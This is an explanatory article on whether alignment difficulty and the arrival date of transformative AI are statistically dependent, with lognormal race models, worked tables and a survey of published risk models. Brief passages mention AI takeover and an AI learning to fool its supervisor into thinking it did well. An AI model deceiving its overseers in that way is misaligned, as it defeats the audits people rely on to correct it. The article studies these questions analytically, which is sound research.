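# Statistical dependence between alignment difficulty and the arrival date of transformative AI

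## The two uncertainties and what dependence between them means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows when it will arrive or how much work it will take to align it, meaning to make it reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The chance that researchers solve alignment in time depends on both unknowns and on whether they are statistically dependent. Alignment might tend to be easy in worlds where AI arrives early, or it might tend to be hard, or the arrival date might carry no information about the difficulty. Many estimates of the risk assume without argument that the two are independent.

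### Transformative AI and its arrival date

The term "transformative AI" comes from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, he added more concrete tests, any one of which is enough. AI would qualify if it could do, without human help, all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It would also qualify if it could do the jobs that in 2016 made up most full-time employment, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of human workers. Finally, it would qualify if surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI became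 the main driver of such a transition.

These tests concern a system's effects on the world, so a system could pass by speeding up a few important sciences while lacking many ordinary human abilities. Karnofsky therefore treats "transformative AI" as mostly less restrictive than three related terms: artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can perform any intellectual task a human can; high-level machine intelligence, which can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person; and superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser writes that, in his experience, most people who encounter the short definition misunderstand it. Using a forecast for one of these terms as a forecast for another therefore requires some care.

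The arrival date, or timeline, is the date when someone first builds transformative AI, and a short timeline means an early date. Authors use somewhat different events to define arrival. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, an essay comparing policies for different futures, measures timelines to the first systems that can fully replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task.

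Expert forecasts of the date have changed quickly, but experts still disagree. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the average forecast of the time left until AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within a five-year window. He advises holding a broad distribution over dates instead of committing to short or long timelines. His own 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 18*. This wide uncertainty makes dependence worth studying, because someone already sure of the date could learn nothing about alignment from it.

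### Alignment difficulty as an amount of work

Here, alignment difficulty means the amount of work researchers must do before anyone can align transformative AI, measured in years at a fixed pace. If the field doubles in size, it may do two such years of work in one calendar year, but the difficulty stays the same.

Most writers use rougher scales. A graph by Chris Olah, of the AI developer Anthropic, arranges opinions along five grades of difficulty, with "trivial" and "steam engine" at the easy end. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, as placing the problem at that end if it only requires training away bad behaviour that is easy to detect. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* allows for the full range of difficulty. At one extreme, current techniques carry over to superintelligence and harmful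 power-seeking never arises by accident. At the other, every system built by deep learning develops power-seeking goals once it becomes superhuman, whatever anyone does to prevent it, so no number of years of work would be enough.

*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* comes closest to quantifying the difficulty of alignment. Its author guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work, which would make the whole job five to ten times what researchers have completed so far, and thinks that at the present rate they will not finish before superintelligence arrives. The author proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining time, but neither would make the problem easier in the sense used here.

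### Independence, dependence and the sign convention

Suppose a commuter records 100 winter school days. The local school closed on 12 of them, so the probability of a closure on any one day was 12%. The morning train ran late on 25 days, and the school closed on 9 of those, so the probability of a closure given a late train was 36%. This is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. Two things are independent when assuming one is true doesn't change the probability of the other. If late trains and school closures had been independent, the school would have closed on 3 of the 25 days with late trains, which is still 12%.

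For AI, let T be the number of years until transformative AI arrives and D the number of years of work that alignment needs. The two are independent if

P(D ≤ d | T = t) = P(D ≤ d) for every d and t,

which means that no arrival date, once known, would change the odds on any level of difficulty. Transformative AI will arrive once, if it arrives at all, so nobody can compile a record of 100 arrivals. The probabilities are degrees of belief, and dependence between T and D is a feature of what a person with a certain body of evidence ought to expect.

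Dependence is positive when early arrival goes with easy alignment and late arrival with hard alignment. It is negative when early arrival goes with hard alignment and late arrival with easy alignment. The sign follows the two counts of years, which rise and fall together under positive dependence; it does not mark good news or bad. A simplified case shows what changes. Let early and late arrival be equally likely, and easy and hard alignment too:

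| | Early, easy | Early, hard | Late, easy | Late, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Positive dependence | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Negative dependence | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Every row gives even odds for early arrival and even odds for easy alignment, so neither forecast alone distinguishes the rows. They differ in the probability that alignment is easy given early arrival, which is 50% under independence, 80% in the positive case and 20% in the negative case. This difference can also change the overall chance that the work finishes in time.

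*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* uses the same two quantities as the axes of a heat map, which shows the policy its authors prefer for each combination. Such a map doesn't need probabilities, but anyone estimating the risk has to decide how likely each combination is. One way is to assume that the two quantities are independent.

### How a common cause links two quantities

Snow delays trains and closes schools, but neither a late train nor a closed school causes the other. Suppose it snowed on 20 of the commuter's 100 days. On those days the train was late 15 times and the school closed 12 times, with both happening on 9 days. On the 80 days without snow, the train was late 10 times and the school never closed. The link disappears once the commuter separates the days by weather. On snowy days the school closed 60% of the time whether the train was late (9 of 15 days) or on time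 (3 of 5), and on the other days it stayed open whether or not the train was late. A late train therefore helps predict a school closure only if the commuter doesn't know whether it snowed.

A common cause is a fact that affects both quantities and so links them, even if neither affects the other. One candidate is the paradigm, the basic method developers use to build AI. The method that works might settle both how soon transformative AI comes and how hard it is to align. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note on which arrival dates people should plan for, gives a clear example for a related pair, the arrival date and the speed of takeoff. Takeoff is the climb from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, which can be fast or slow enough to give people years to react. Forethought argues that if each small gain in intelligence is difficult,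 expensive or time-consuming, AI will both arrive later and take off more slowly.

The strength of a dependence varies with what a person already knows. Someone who knew which paradigm would lead to transformative AI would learn less from its arrival date about how hard alignment is.

### Difficulty given the date, and failure given the date

Early arrival makes failure more likely even if the date is independent of the difficulty, because it leaves less time for alignment work. Suppose alignment needs 5, 15 or 25 years of work, with equal probability, and that these odds are the same for every arrival date. If AI arrives in 10 years, researchers finish in time only in the 5-year case, so the chance of failure is two in three. If it arrives in 20 years, they also finish in the 15-year case, and the chance of failure falls to one in three.

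Even if alignment difficulty and arrival date are independent, the chance of failure falls as the date moves later. Positive dependence makes that fall shallower, and can reverse it if strong enough, while negative dependence makes it steeper. A forecaster who gives a higher chance of catastrophe for early arrival may therefore still believe that difficulty and date are independent.

In one note, Forethought judges the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, to be lower on longer timelines. Part of the reasoning is that the safety field would have more years to grow, and the world would have eight or eighteen more years of science, mathematics and philosophy if full automation of AI research came in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027. Those years increase the amount of work that gets done without reducing the amount that alignment requires at a fixed pace, so the note's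 overall judgment about risk can't be used as a judgment about difficulty.

Failure can also have causes besides running out of time, so a high forecast of catastrophe is compatible with a low D. The steam-engine essay, for example, expresses doubt that the world can solve even an easy version of the problem unless governments and AI developers take the risk of extinction more seriously.

### Learning the date, and changing it

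*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that most research on timelines tries to predict when superintelligence will come, as though the date were fixed, and that much less asks which date would most reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Predicting the date and determining which date would be best require different probabilities.

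A delay in transformative AI can be evidence about how hard alignment is, depending on what caused the delay. If transformative AI has not arrived by 2045 because large language models reached their limits and researchers had to look for another method, the delay is evidence about what kind of world this is, possibly including how hard alignment is in it. If it has not arrived because governments agreed to halt its development, the delay is evidence that the agreement held, but it reveals very little about the difficulty of alignment. In the notation of causal inference, P(D | T = t) is the distribution of difficulty on learning that AI arrives at t, and P(D | do(T = t)) is the distribution when someone causes it to arrive at t.

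If late arrival and hard alignment go together only because they share a common cause, their correlation is no argument against slowing AI down, because a deliberate delay would not change that cause. The scenarios in Forethought's note are about learning the arrival date rather than changing it. For example, its 2035 world may have gone through a brief slump after the present paradigm hit its limits, and a law passed in 2026 could not create that history.

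A deliberate delay does have effects of its own, with no common cause involved. It gives researchers more time, and it can build up a compute overhang, which is existing computing power that is not yet used for AI. Capability could jump once somebody uses it. *Steelmanning OpenAI's Short-Timelines Slow-Takeoff Goal* illustrates the overhang by imagining that the hardware of the 2030s had already existed when language models first appeared. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* raises it as a danger of a moratorium that stops frontier research while chips continue to improve.

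### One person's beliefs, and a correlation across people

Correlation across forecasters' estimates is different from dependence within one forecaster's beliefs. Suppose Ruth expects transformative AI in about 10 years and thinks alignment needs about 30 years of work, while Karim expects it in about 40 years and thinks alignment needs about 10. Across the two of them, early arrival goes with hard alignment. Yet each may regard the date and the difficulty as independent, in which case Ruth would still estimate 30 years of work if she learned that AI was 40 years away. Conversely, a hundred people might all give the same central estimates, leaving no correlation across them, even though each believes that early arrival would be a strong sign of easy alignment.

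A survey in which each person gives one date and one level of difficulty measures how the two answers are related across people. To find out whether a particular person treats the two as dependent, the surveyor has to ask that person how hard alignment would be if transformative AI came early and how hard it would be if it came late.

The two are not entirely separate. A reader who follows Ord's advice to respond to expert disagreement with a broad distribution, and who cannot choose between Ruth and Karim, might give each an even chance of being right about everything. For that reader, arrival date and alignment difficulty are negatively dependent, though they are not for either forecaster, because news of an early arrival would favour Ruth, who also thinks alignment is hard. Whether this is reasonable depends on why Ruth and Karim differ. If one disagreement about how AI works explains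 their differences on both questions, it makes sense to accept or reject each forecaster's two estimates together. If Ruth is simply more pessimistic, she could be right about the date and wrong about the difficulty, and the reader should not link them.

### The two rival intuitions

Forethought's note contains intuitions for both positive and negative dependence. The intuition for positive dependence is that AI that arrives soon will probably come from the current paradigm, in which models learn from human text and so gain an understanding of human values that makes them easier to align. The intuition for negative dependence is that AI that arrives soon will probably involve a fast takeoff, in which the weaker, trusted models that people would use to train and monitor stronger ones are less able to keep up.

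## How an assumed correlation changes the chance that alignment is solved in time

A small model can show how much dependence could change the chance of success. Its inputs are illustrative, not forecasts. As before, T is the number of years until transformative AI arrives, and D is the number of years of work that alignment needs. In the model, researchers do one year of work per calendar year, so they solve alignment in time if D is no larger than T.

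### A race between two uncertain quantities

Let T and D both be lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. A lognormal quantity is never negative, and it is as likely to exceed twice its median as to fall below half of it. That suits a waiting time or a workload that people can only guess to within some factor. The model has five inputs:

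- μT and μD are the means of ln T and ln D. They fix the medians, because the median of T is e raised to the power μT.
- σT and σD are the standard deviations of ln T and ln D, and they measure how uncertain each quantity is.
- r is the correlation between ln T and ln D. It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive r means positive dependence.

Success requires ln T − ln D to be at least zero. If the two logarithms are jointly normal, their difference is normal too, with mean μT − μD and variance σT² + σD² − 2rσTσD. Dependence enters through the last term, since the gap between two quantities varies less when they rise and fall together. The chance that a normal quantity is above zero depends only on how many standard deviations its mean lies above zero, so

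P(success) = Φ((μT − μD) / √(σT² + σD² − 2rσTσD)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is at most z. Φ(0) is one half.

Suppose the median of T is 8 years, the median of D is 24 years, σT is 0.8 and σD is 1.2. AI then has about a 68% chance of arriving in 3.6 to 18 years, and alignment has the same chance of needing 7 to 80 years of work. The numerator is ln 8 − ln 24, or −1.10. At r = 0 the denominator is √2.08, or 1.44, so the ratio is −0.76 and the chance of success is 22%. The denominator falls to 1.06 at r = 0.5, which lowers the chance to 15%, and rises to 1.74 at r = −0.5, which raises the chance to 26%.

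If alignment needs a median of only 4 years of work, the numerator becomes +0.69 and the correlation has the opposite effect:

| Chance of success | r = −0.5 | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median work 24 years | 26% | 22% | 15% |
| Median work 4 years | 65% | 68% | 74% |

Positive dependence moves the chance of success away from one half in both rows because it makes both lucky and unlucky worlds rarer. A world is lucky if AI arrives after its median date and alignment needs less than its median amount of work, and unlucky if AI arrives before that date and alignment needs more than that amount. Each kind of world has a probability of 25% at r = 0, 17% at r = 0.5 and 33% at r = −0.5. When the typical world ends in failure, researchers succeed mostly in lucky worlds, so positive dependence lowers their chance of success. It raises that chance when the typical world ends in success,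 because they then fail mostly in unlucky worlds.

The correlation therefore cannot turn a likely failure into a likely success, because whether the chance of success is above or below 50% depends only on the medians. If the medians are equal, the chance is 50% at every correlation. The effect is still large enough to matter. In the pessimistic row, assuming r = 0 when the true value is 0.5 produces the same error in the chance of success as putting the median arrival at 8 years when it should be 5.4.

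### Success given the arrival date

A person who learns the arrival date should also revise the estimate of the work. If AI arrives after t years, ln D is still normal, but its mean becomes μD + r(σD/σT)(ln t − μT) and its standard deviation shrinks to σD√(1 − r²). Asking again how likely D is to be at most t gives

P(success | T = t) = Φ([μT − μD + (1 − rσD/σT)(ln t − μT)] / [σD√(1 − r²)]).

With a median of 24 years of work, the results are as follows:

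| Correlation | Arrival after 3 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = −0.5 | 0.3% | 15% | 69% |
| r = 0 | 4% | 18% | 44% |
| r = 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| r = 2/3 | 11% | 11% | 11% |

At r = 0.5, learning that AI will arrive in 3 years lowers the median amount of work alignment needs from 24 years to 11.5, which offsets part of the lost time. Learning that it will arrive in 20 years raises the median to 48, which cancels most of the benefit of the extra time. At r = −0.5 the revisions are reversed, with a median of 50 years of work for the early date and 12 for the late one, so the chance of solving alignment in time rises very steeply with the arrival date. Arrival after exactly 8 years, the median date, leaves the median amount of work at 24 years for any r. When r is not zero, however, knowing the date reduces the uncertainty about the amount of work, which is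 why the middle column falls from 18% to 15% at both r = 0.5 and r = −0.5.

The date t appears in the formula only in the term (1 − rσD/σT)(ln t − μT). That term vanishes when r = σT/σD, which is 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, in this example. The median amount of work is then proportional to the time available, so the chance of finishing is the same for every arrival date. When r is above two thirds, the chance of success is lower for later arrival dates. At r = 0.8, it falls from 10.5% for arrival after 3 years to 3.8% for arrival after 20.

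In this model, a flat curve, with the same risk for every arrival date, implies strong positive dependence between date and difficulty. If the two were independent, the chance of solving alignment in time would rise from 4% to 44% as the arrival date got later. The curve is flat only when r = σT/σD. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, forecasters who are less uncertain about the work than about the date cannot get a flat curve at any correlation. Toby Ord's 80% range of 3 to 100 years until transformative AI corresponds to a σT of about 1.37 if it is lognormal. With that range and a σD of 1.2, later arrival raises the chance of success at every possible correlation.

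All of these figures are for someone who learns the arrival date, and deliberately delaying AI has different effects. Suppose the correlation comes entirely from a common cause that the delay doesn't change, and governments hold back AI that would have arrived after 3 years so that it arrives after 20. At r = 0.5, the median amount of work needed is still 11.5 years, so the delay raises the chance of success from 10% to 70%. Someone who had only learned that AI would take 20 years would put the chance at 20%. At r = −0.5, the delay raises the chance to only 19%, while someone who had only learned the date would put it at 69%. At r = 0, both figures are 44%. A positive correlation therefore flattens the curve and also makes delay most valuable when AI would otherwise come early.

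### Two paradigms and no causal link

A correlation coefficient measures dependence without identifying its cause. One possible common cause is the AI paradigm, which may affect both how hard alignment is and when transformative AI arrives. A numerical example shows how strong a dependence this can create.

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that current methods are enough to reach transformative AI. If they are, transformative AI arrives within ten years with probability 0.8, and alignment is moderately difficult with probability 0.6 and very difficult otherwise. If the field needs a new method, the probability of arrival within ten years drops to 0.2 and the probability of moderate difficulty drops to 0.3. Suppose also that the arrival date and the difficulty are independent within each case.

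AI arrives within ten years with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%. Cases where current methods were enough make up 0.48 of that 0.56, so early arrival raises the probability that they were enough from 60% to 86%. The chance of moderate difficulty given early arrival is then 0.86 × 0.6 + 0.14 × 0.3, or 56%. Late arrival lowers the probability that current methods were enough to 27% and, by the same calculation, the chance of moderate difficulty to 38%. Before the arrival date is known, the chance of moderate difficulty is 48%.

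Dependence that comes from a common cause tends to be weaker than the links that produce it. The paradigm changes the chance of early arrival by 60 percentage points and the chance of moderate difficulty by 30, but learning whether arrival is early or late changes the chance of moderate difficulty by only 18. The effect shrinks because the date is imperfect evidence of the paradigm, and the paradigm is an imperfect guide to the difficulty. A correlation of about 0.27 in the lognormal model produces roughly the same dependence, and in the pessimistic case it lowers the overall chance of success from 22% to 19%. A common cause would have to determine both the arrival date and the difficulty much more tightly to produce the r of two thirds that makes the curve flat.

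The sign of the correlation depends on which paradigm is easier to align. If we swap the 0.6 and the 0.3 for moderate difficulty, its probability is 34% given early arrival and 52% given late arrival. This calculation doesn't settle whether AI built with current methods would be easier to align.

### How published models treat the two inputs

No published model of AI risk appears to let users set a correlation between the arrival date and the amount of alignment work. Several include both quantities in some form, but as separate inputs.

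The closest calculation to the race above is in *Safety timelines*, a 2022 post by Apart Research. At a gathering in London, fourteen people drew their forecasts for AGI on a whiteboard, then tried to do the same for the solution to alignment. Few had a date for the solution, and those who did ended up at 2037. The post turns this into a normal distribution centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of 10 years. It draws solution dates from that distribution and, separately, AGI dates from a Metaculus forecast. The solution comes first in 58.73% of the draws. Drawing the dates separately amounts to assuming that they are independent, though the post offers the 2037 distribution only as an illustration.

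Assuming independence may do little harm here, because the result is close to one half. If the AGI forecast were also normal with a standard deviation of 10 years, a correlation of 0.5 would raise the result to about 62% and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to about 57%. The post's second step depends more on independence. It takes the average probability of doom from 24 researchers, 28.73%, and reduces it year by year as a solution becomes more likely to exist. The post acknowledges that many such estimates already allow for safety work, so this reduction may count some of that work twice. It also uses the same distribution of solution dates for every AGI date, so later arrival always looks safer.

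*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* reaches a similar result with a straight line. Its author guesses that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each further year of alignment research removes about one percentage point, so the problem takes about 50 years to solve. In terms of D, this means a 50% chance that alignment needs no further work, with the other 50% spread evenly over the next 50 years of work. According to the essay, progress might slow down as researchers use up the easy problems. It might speed up if the number of researchers grows, and work done shortly before arrival may be more relevant because researchers will know which kind of system they have to align. The author guesses that these effects roughly combine into a straight line, which stays the same whatever the arrival date reveals about the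 difficulty of alignment.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a more detailed model to work out how fast donors should spend. Users enter two points from their AGI forecast, and the model fits a lognormal distribution to them. They enter difficulty separately, as the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately and how steeply that chance rises as spending adds to research and to influence over developers. Cook and Corlouer ran nine combinations, pairing median arrival dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 with immediate chances of success of 25% (easy), 10% (medium) and 4% (hard).

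Their results show that dependence can affect decisions as well as forecasts. If AGI is likely around 2030, the best average spending rate over the decade to 2030 is about 35% of capital a year in the hard case and 25% in the easy case. For a 2050 median the order reverses, with roughly 5–6.5% in the hard case and 15% in the easy one. Positive dependence makes the early-easy (about 25%) and late-hard (5–6.5%) combinations more likely, while negative dependence does the same for early-hard (about 35%) and late-easy (15%). The best rate for a mixture of worlds is not the average of the best rates for each, but a donor who believes in negative dependence probably has reason to spend faster.

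Cook later added a simulation that draws nearly every parameter at random and favours a constant spending rate of 4–6% a year. Its description mentions no correlation between arrival and difficulty. One part of the original model does push towards positive dependence, because research loses value with age. Cook guesses that only about 1% to 30% of the work on 2022 language models would still be useful if AGI did not arrive until 2050. Losing completed work has the same effect as adding to the work still required, so a later arrival makes the problem larger in practice.

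Another family of models multiplies the probabilities of successive steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six premises about events before 2070, from the feasibility of powerful AI agents to existential catastrophe. One premise is that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Multiplying Carlsmith's credences gives roughly a 5% chance of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly multiplies the probabilities that transformative AI arrives, that AI takes over if transformative AI arrives, and that the AI is misaligned if it takes over. It also includes a path on which an aligned AI accidentally causes a catastrophe, for example through pollution whose dangers emerge only later.

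Multiplying conditional probabilities does not assume independence. A credence about alignment given arrival before 2070 is already an average over every arrival date in that period, and it can include any dependence the forecaster believes in. But a reader who moves the expected arrival date from 2055 to 2030 and keeps the same credence about alignment has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the difficulty of alignment is independent of the arrival date.

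*A model based approach to AI existential risk*, part of the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model. The model treats disagreement between experts as a further layer of uncertainty, since one expert may give a step a probability of 15% and another 80%. Participants in a workshop on the model found the later steps hard to judge, because a single probability had to cover worlds with sudden and gradual takeoffs, and worlds in which aligned systems were already helping with defence. If arrival date and difficulty are linked through the type of world, averaging over those types hides the link. A model that samples experts can preserve the link only by drawing all of an expert's answers together.

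Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence would most benefit people alive today, assuming that the risk at launch falls as safety work advances. He varies the initial risk and the speed of safety progress separately. Waiting is most valuable when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify it. Since people choose the launch date in this model, the curve relating risk to delay should exclude any correlation between the two that comes from a common cause.

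Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the takeoff itself. The monthly hazard is

λ = [h(F) + k(F)Ḟ]e^(−S),

where F is the capability level, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The function h measures the danger of having a system of a given capability in use, and k the danger of training a stronger one. At the baseline rate, a year of safety research cuts both dangers at every later level to about 36% of what they would have been. Three racing companies get through takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule on research stretches it to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so they are not findings about the real world. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25% and takeoffs of 9 to 36 months, but changes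 these inputs one at a time. A world in which takeoff is short and alignment is unusually hard for the same underlying reason falls outside those tests.

### When the simple model misleads

The race between T and D assumes that researchers work at a fixed pace, but *How Hard a Problem Is Alignment?* calls for faster growth, which implies that the field is already growing. Suppose that the field doubles in size every five years. Measured in years of work at today's pace, it then does 3.7 years' worth in the first 3 years, 15 in the first 8 and 108 in the first 20. In the pessimistic case with r = 0, the chance of success given arrival in year 3, 8 or 20 rises from 4%, 18% and 44% to 6%, 34% and 90%. For that chance to be the same at every date, the median amount of work required would now have to grow faster than the time available. Around year 3 that takes a correlation of about 0.8, and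 by year 8 it would take one greater than 1, which is impossible.

AI may also do part of the research. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will speed up most areas of capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for most areas of safety research. That would bring the arrival date closer before alignment work sped up to match. The time to arrival and the amount of alignment work done would then depend directly on each other, and assuming a fixed pace of work per calendar year would overstate how much researchers can finish.

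The lognormal shape is another simplification. Cook and Corlouer cite a Metaculus forecast from October 2022 that gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. Counting from 2022, the first two dates imply a σT of about 1.2 and the last two imply about 1.5, so no single lognormal fits all three. A lognormal fitted to the first two dates would have a shorter late tail than the forecast does.

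A single correlation coefficient also spreads the dependence across all arrival dates, but the dependence might exist only at one extreme. In the optimistic case with a median of 4 years of work and r = 0, the overall chance of success is 68%, and AI has an 11% chance of arriving within 3 years. If it could arrive that early only through a takeoff too sudden for any alignment work to succeed, the overall chance of success would fall by less than 4.5 percentage points. But the chance of success given arrival in 3 years would fall from 41% to zero. A value of r chosen to match the small overall change would badly understate the danger of early arrival.

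The largest omission may be worlds where time does not decide the outcome. Cook and Corlouer distinguish worlds where AGI goes well whatever anyone does, worlds where it goes badly regardless, and worlds where effort can change the odds. They fit their difficulty input only to the last kind, because the other two affect the probability of success but not the best spending plan.

Additional years can add little to the chance of success if AI will probably go well anyway, as some researchers believe. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds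 It, Everyone Dies*, takes an opposite view. On this view, lack of time is only part of the difficulty, because mistakes are lethal. Astronomers could hold a wrong model of the heavens until observations corrected it, but people who misjudge a superintelligence may not survive to learn from the mistake. More time can do harm in one special case of Gan's model, where the danger comes only from having a capable system in use and is the same at every level of capability, so slower development just prolongs the exposure.

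If time makes no difference in most worlds, the curve of success against arrival date can be nearly flat even when date and difficulty are independent in the rest. Suppose alignment succeeds regardless of time in 40% of worlds, fails regardless in another 40%, and follows the pessimistic lognormal case with r = 0 in the remaining 20%. The chance of success is then 41% for arrival after 3 years, 44% after 8 and 49% after 20. A forecaster could distinguish this mixture from strong positive dependence by asking how much a deliberate delay from year 3 to year 20 would help. In the mixture, the delay raises the chance of success from 41% to 49%. In the lognormal model with r = 2/3 from a common cause, where the curve is perfectly flat, the same delay raises it from 11% to 81%.

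## Theoretical arguments from the kind of AI that would arrive early

In the two-paradigm example, the sign of the dependence came from an assumption about which kind of AI is easier to align. The arguments for both answers start from a common cause, which is how much new insight researchers still need to build transformative AI. If they need little, companies can build it early by enlarging and refining existing methods. If they need a lot, it will arrive later, after new discoveries, and will probably have an unfamiliar design. Some researchers think the early kind would be easier to align because it would learn from human writing. Others think it would be harder because its builders would rely on brute force and understand very little of what they built.

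### Missing insight and the arrival date

In 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about the nature of intelligence. Progress towards it depends mostly on computing power, data and engineering, which companies can buy on a fairly predictable schedule. Nobody can schedule a discovery, so AI that depends on one will probably come later and be harder to forecast.

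This link between insight and date is loose, because a new method could also come early. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that AGI will come from a paradigm very different from language models, and Byrnes has guessed elsewhere that the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away. In reply to that guess, one reader saw no strong reason to expect a much better paradigm within 5 or 10 years, and a commenter answered that computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. A training run with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025, and the commenter expected this to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many small teams could afford to look for a new method at that price. Even so, the commenter gave AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving within a decade if progress on current methods fizzled out.

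Transformative AI could also arrive late without any new method. One of Forethought's two routes to full automation of AI research in 2035 is steady progress, slower than today's. So although an early date is decent evidence that current methods were enough, a late date is weaker evidence that they were not.

### What language models take from human text

The argument for positive dependence has four premises:

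1. If transformative AI arrives early, it will probably be a language model or a close descendant of one.
2. Training on human text gives such a model human concepts and, with them, a good deal of human behaviour.
3. A system that starts out with these needs less alignment work than one that doesn't.
4. If transformative AI arrives late, it will probably have a design without this advantage.

Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, argued for the second and third premises in 2022. A few years earlier, researchers had expected that the likely route to AGI would be agents that learn from scratch in a wide range of games. Such an agent would pursue a simple score, such as survival or victory, and would know little about people. Its developers would have to invent an objective that matched human values and teach the agent about human society and what people care about. Language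 models, by contrast, already contain much of that knowledge when pretraining ends. Leike added that they do not pursue their own goals in the world by default, and that developers can change their objectives fairly easily.

Forethought also compares the current paradigm with an AI that learns only to win strategy games such as StarCraft, and concludes that the current paradigm "might be unusually safe". It calls this the most convincing consideration against its view that takeover is less likely on longer timelines, but does not find it strong enough to overturn that view.

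However, an agent from the game-playing tradition could learn a great deal about what people value without acting on those values or becoming any kinder. Hunters and soldiers, for example, work out what others are thinking in order to kill them. Byrnes gives the example of a person with no social instincts who sees a man called Ahmed queuing for ice cream. The observer learns what Ahmed wants, how the queue works and what happens to people who stand in it, but has no reason to join the queue unless they already like ice cream.

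Byrnes thinks language models are different because pretraining turns observations directly into behaviour. During pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. If the next letter is an "a", training makes the model more likely to produce an "a" in that context, without any reward or wish to imitate. A person who watches someone skateboard may or may not want to copy them, depending partly on whether they admire the skateboarder, but a pretrained model continues text the way a human writer would have. Because the writers' habits and desires shaped what they wrote, the model picks up something like those too.

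Byrnes estimates that about 99% of competent behaviour in the language models of 2025 comes from this source. He supports the figure with a partly invented example of a model asked for a difficult mathematical proof. The chance of a correct answer might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on human or AI feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. (In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out and adjusts itself to earn more reward.) On these numbers, pretraining supplies 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, or 95%.

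This way of counting exaggerates the importance of pretraining. Most of the 47 factors of ten go into producing grammatical, relevant mathematics at all, which any competent model must do whatever its goals are. The later stages still raise the chance of success 300-fold, and they could have just as much influence on which of many human-like ways of acting the model adopts. Rewards could therefore determine much of a model's conduct even if nearly all its fluency comes from human text.

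Models also learn concepts from human text that developers would rather they did not use. According to *Success without dignity*, an essay that imagines how the world might avoid an AI catastrophe, extensive pretraining could give an AI the ordinary human idea of doing what its supervisor hopes for, but it could equally give the AI the idea of fooling the supervisor into thinking it did well. The essay suggests that an AI of roughly human ability might find it hard to fool supervisors who carry out even basic audits. That protection would weaken as AI became more capable than the auditors.

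Another possible advantage of early AI is that researchers can already study its predecessors. If scaled-up language models become transformative, experiments on current models are experiments on earlier versions of the transformative system. Researchers can't run equivalent experiments on a paradigm that hasn't been invented yet.

This advantage is smaller if the most important behaviour appears only in more capable models. Developers can't see how a model that writes only one paragraph at a time would develop a character over a novel, so they can't check whether it has the preferences they intended. They also learn little about how a model would pursue a plan over several months if it can work for only an hour. Leike himself warned that aligning systems smarter than people would look very different from aligning the models of the time.

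### The unfamiliar design that might come later

The fourth premise concerns AI that arrives late, and Byrnes gives the most detailed reasons to expect such AI to be hard to align. He calls the paradigm he expects "brain-like AGI" because it would use the same learning tricks as the human brain, and it would rely on reinforcement learning throughout. He thinks its safety properties would be closer to those of MuZero, a DeepMind system that taught itself board games and video games, than to those of a language model. Such a system would treat written records of good conduct as just more information about how people behave.

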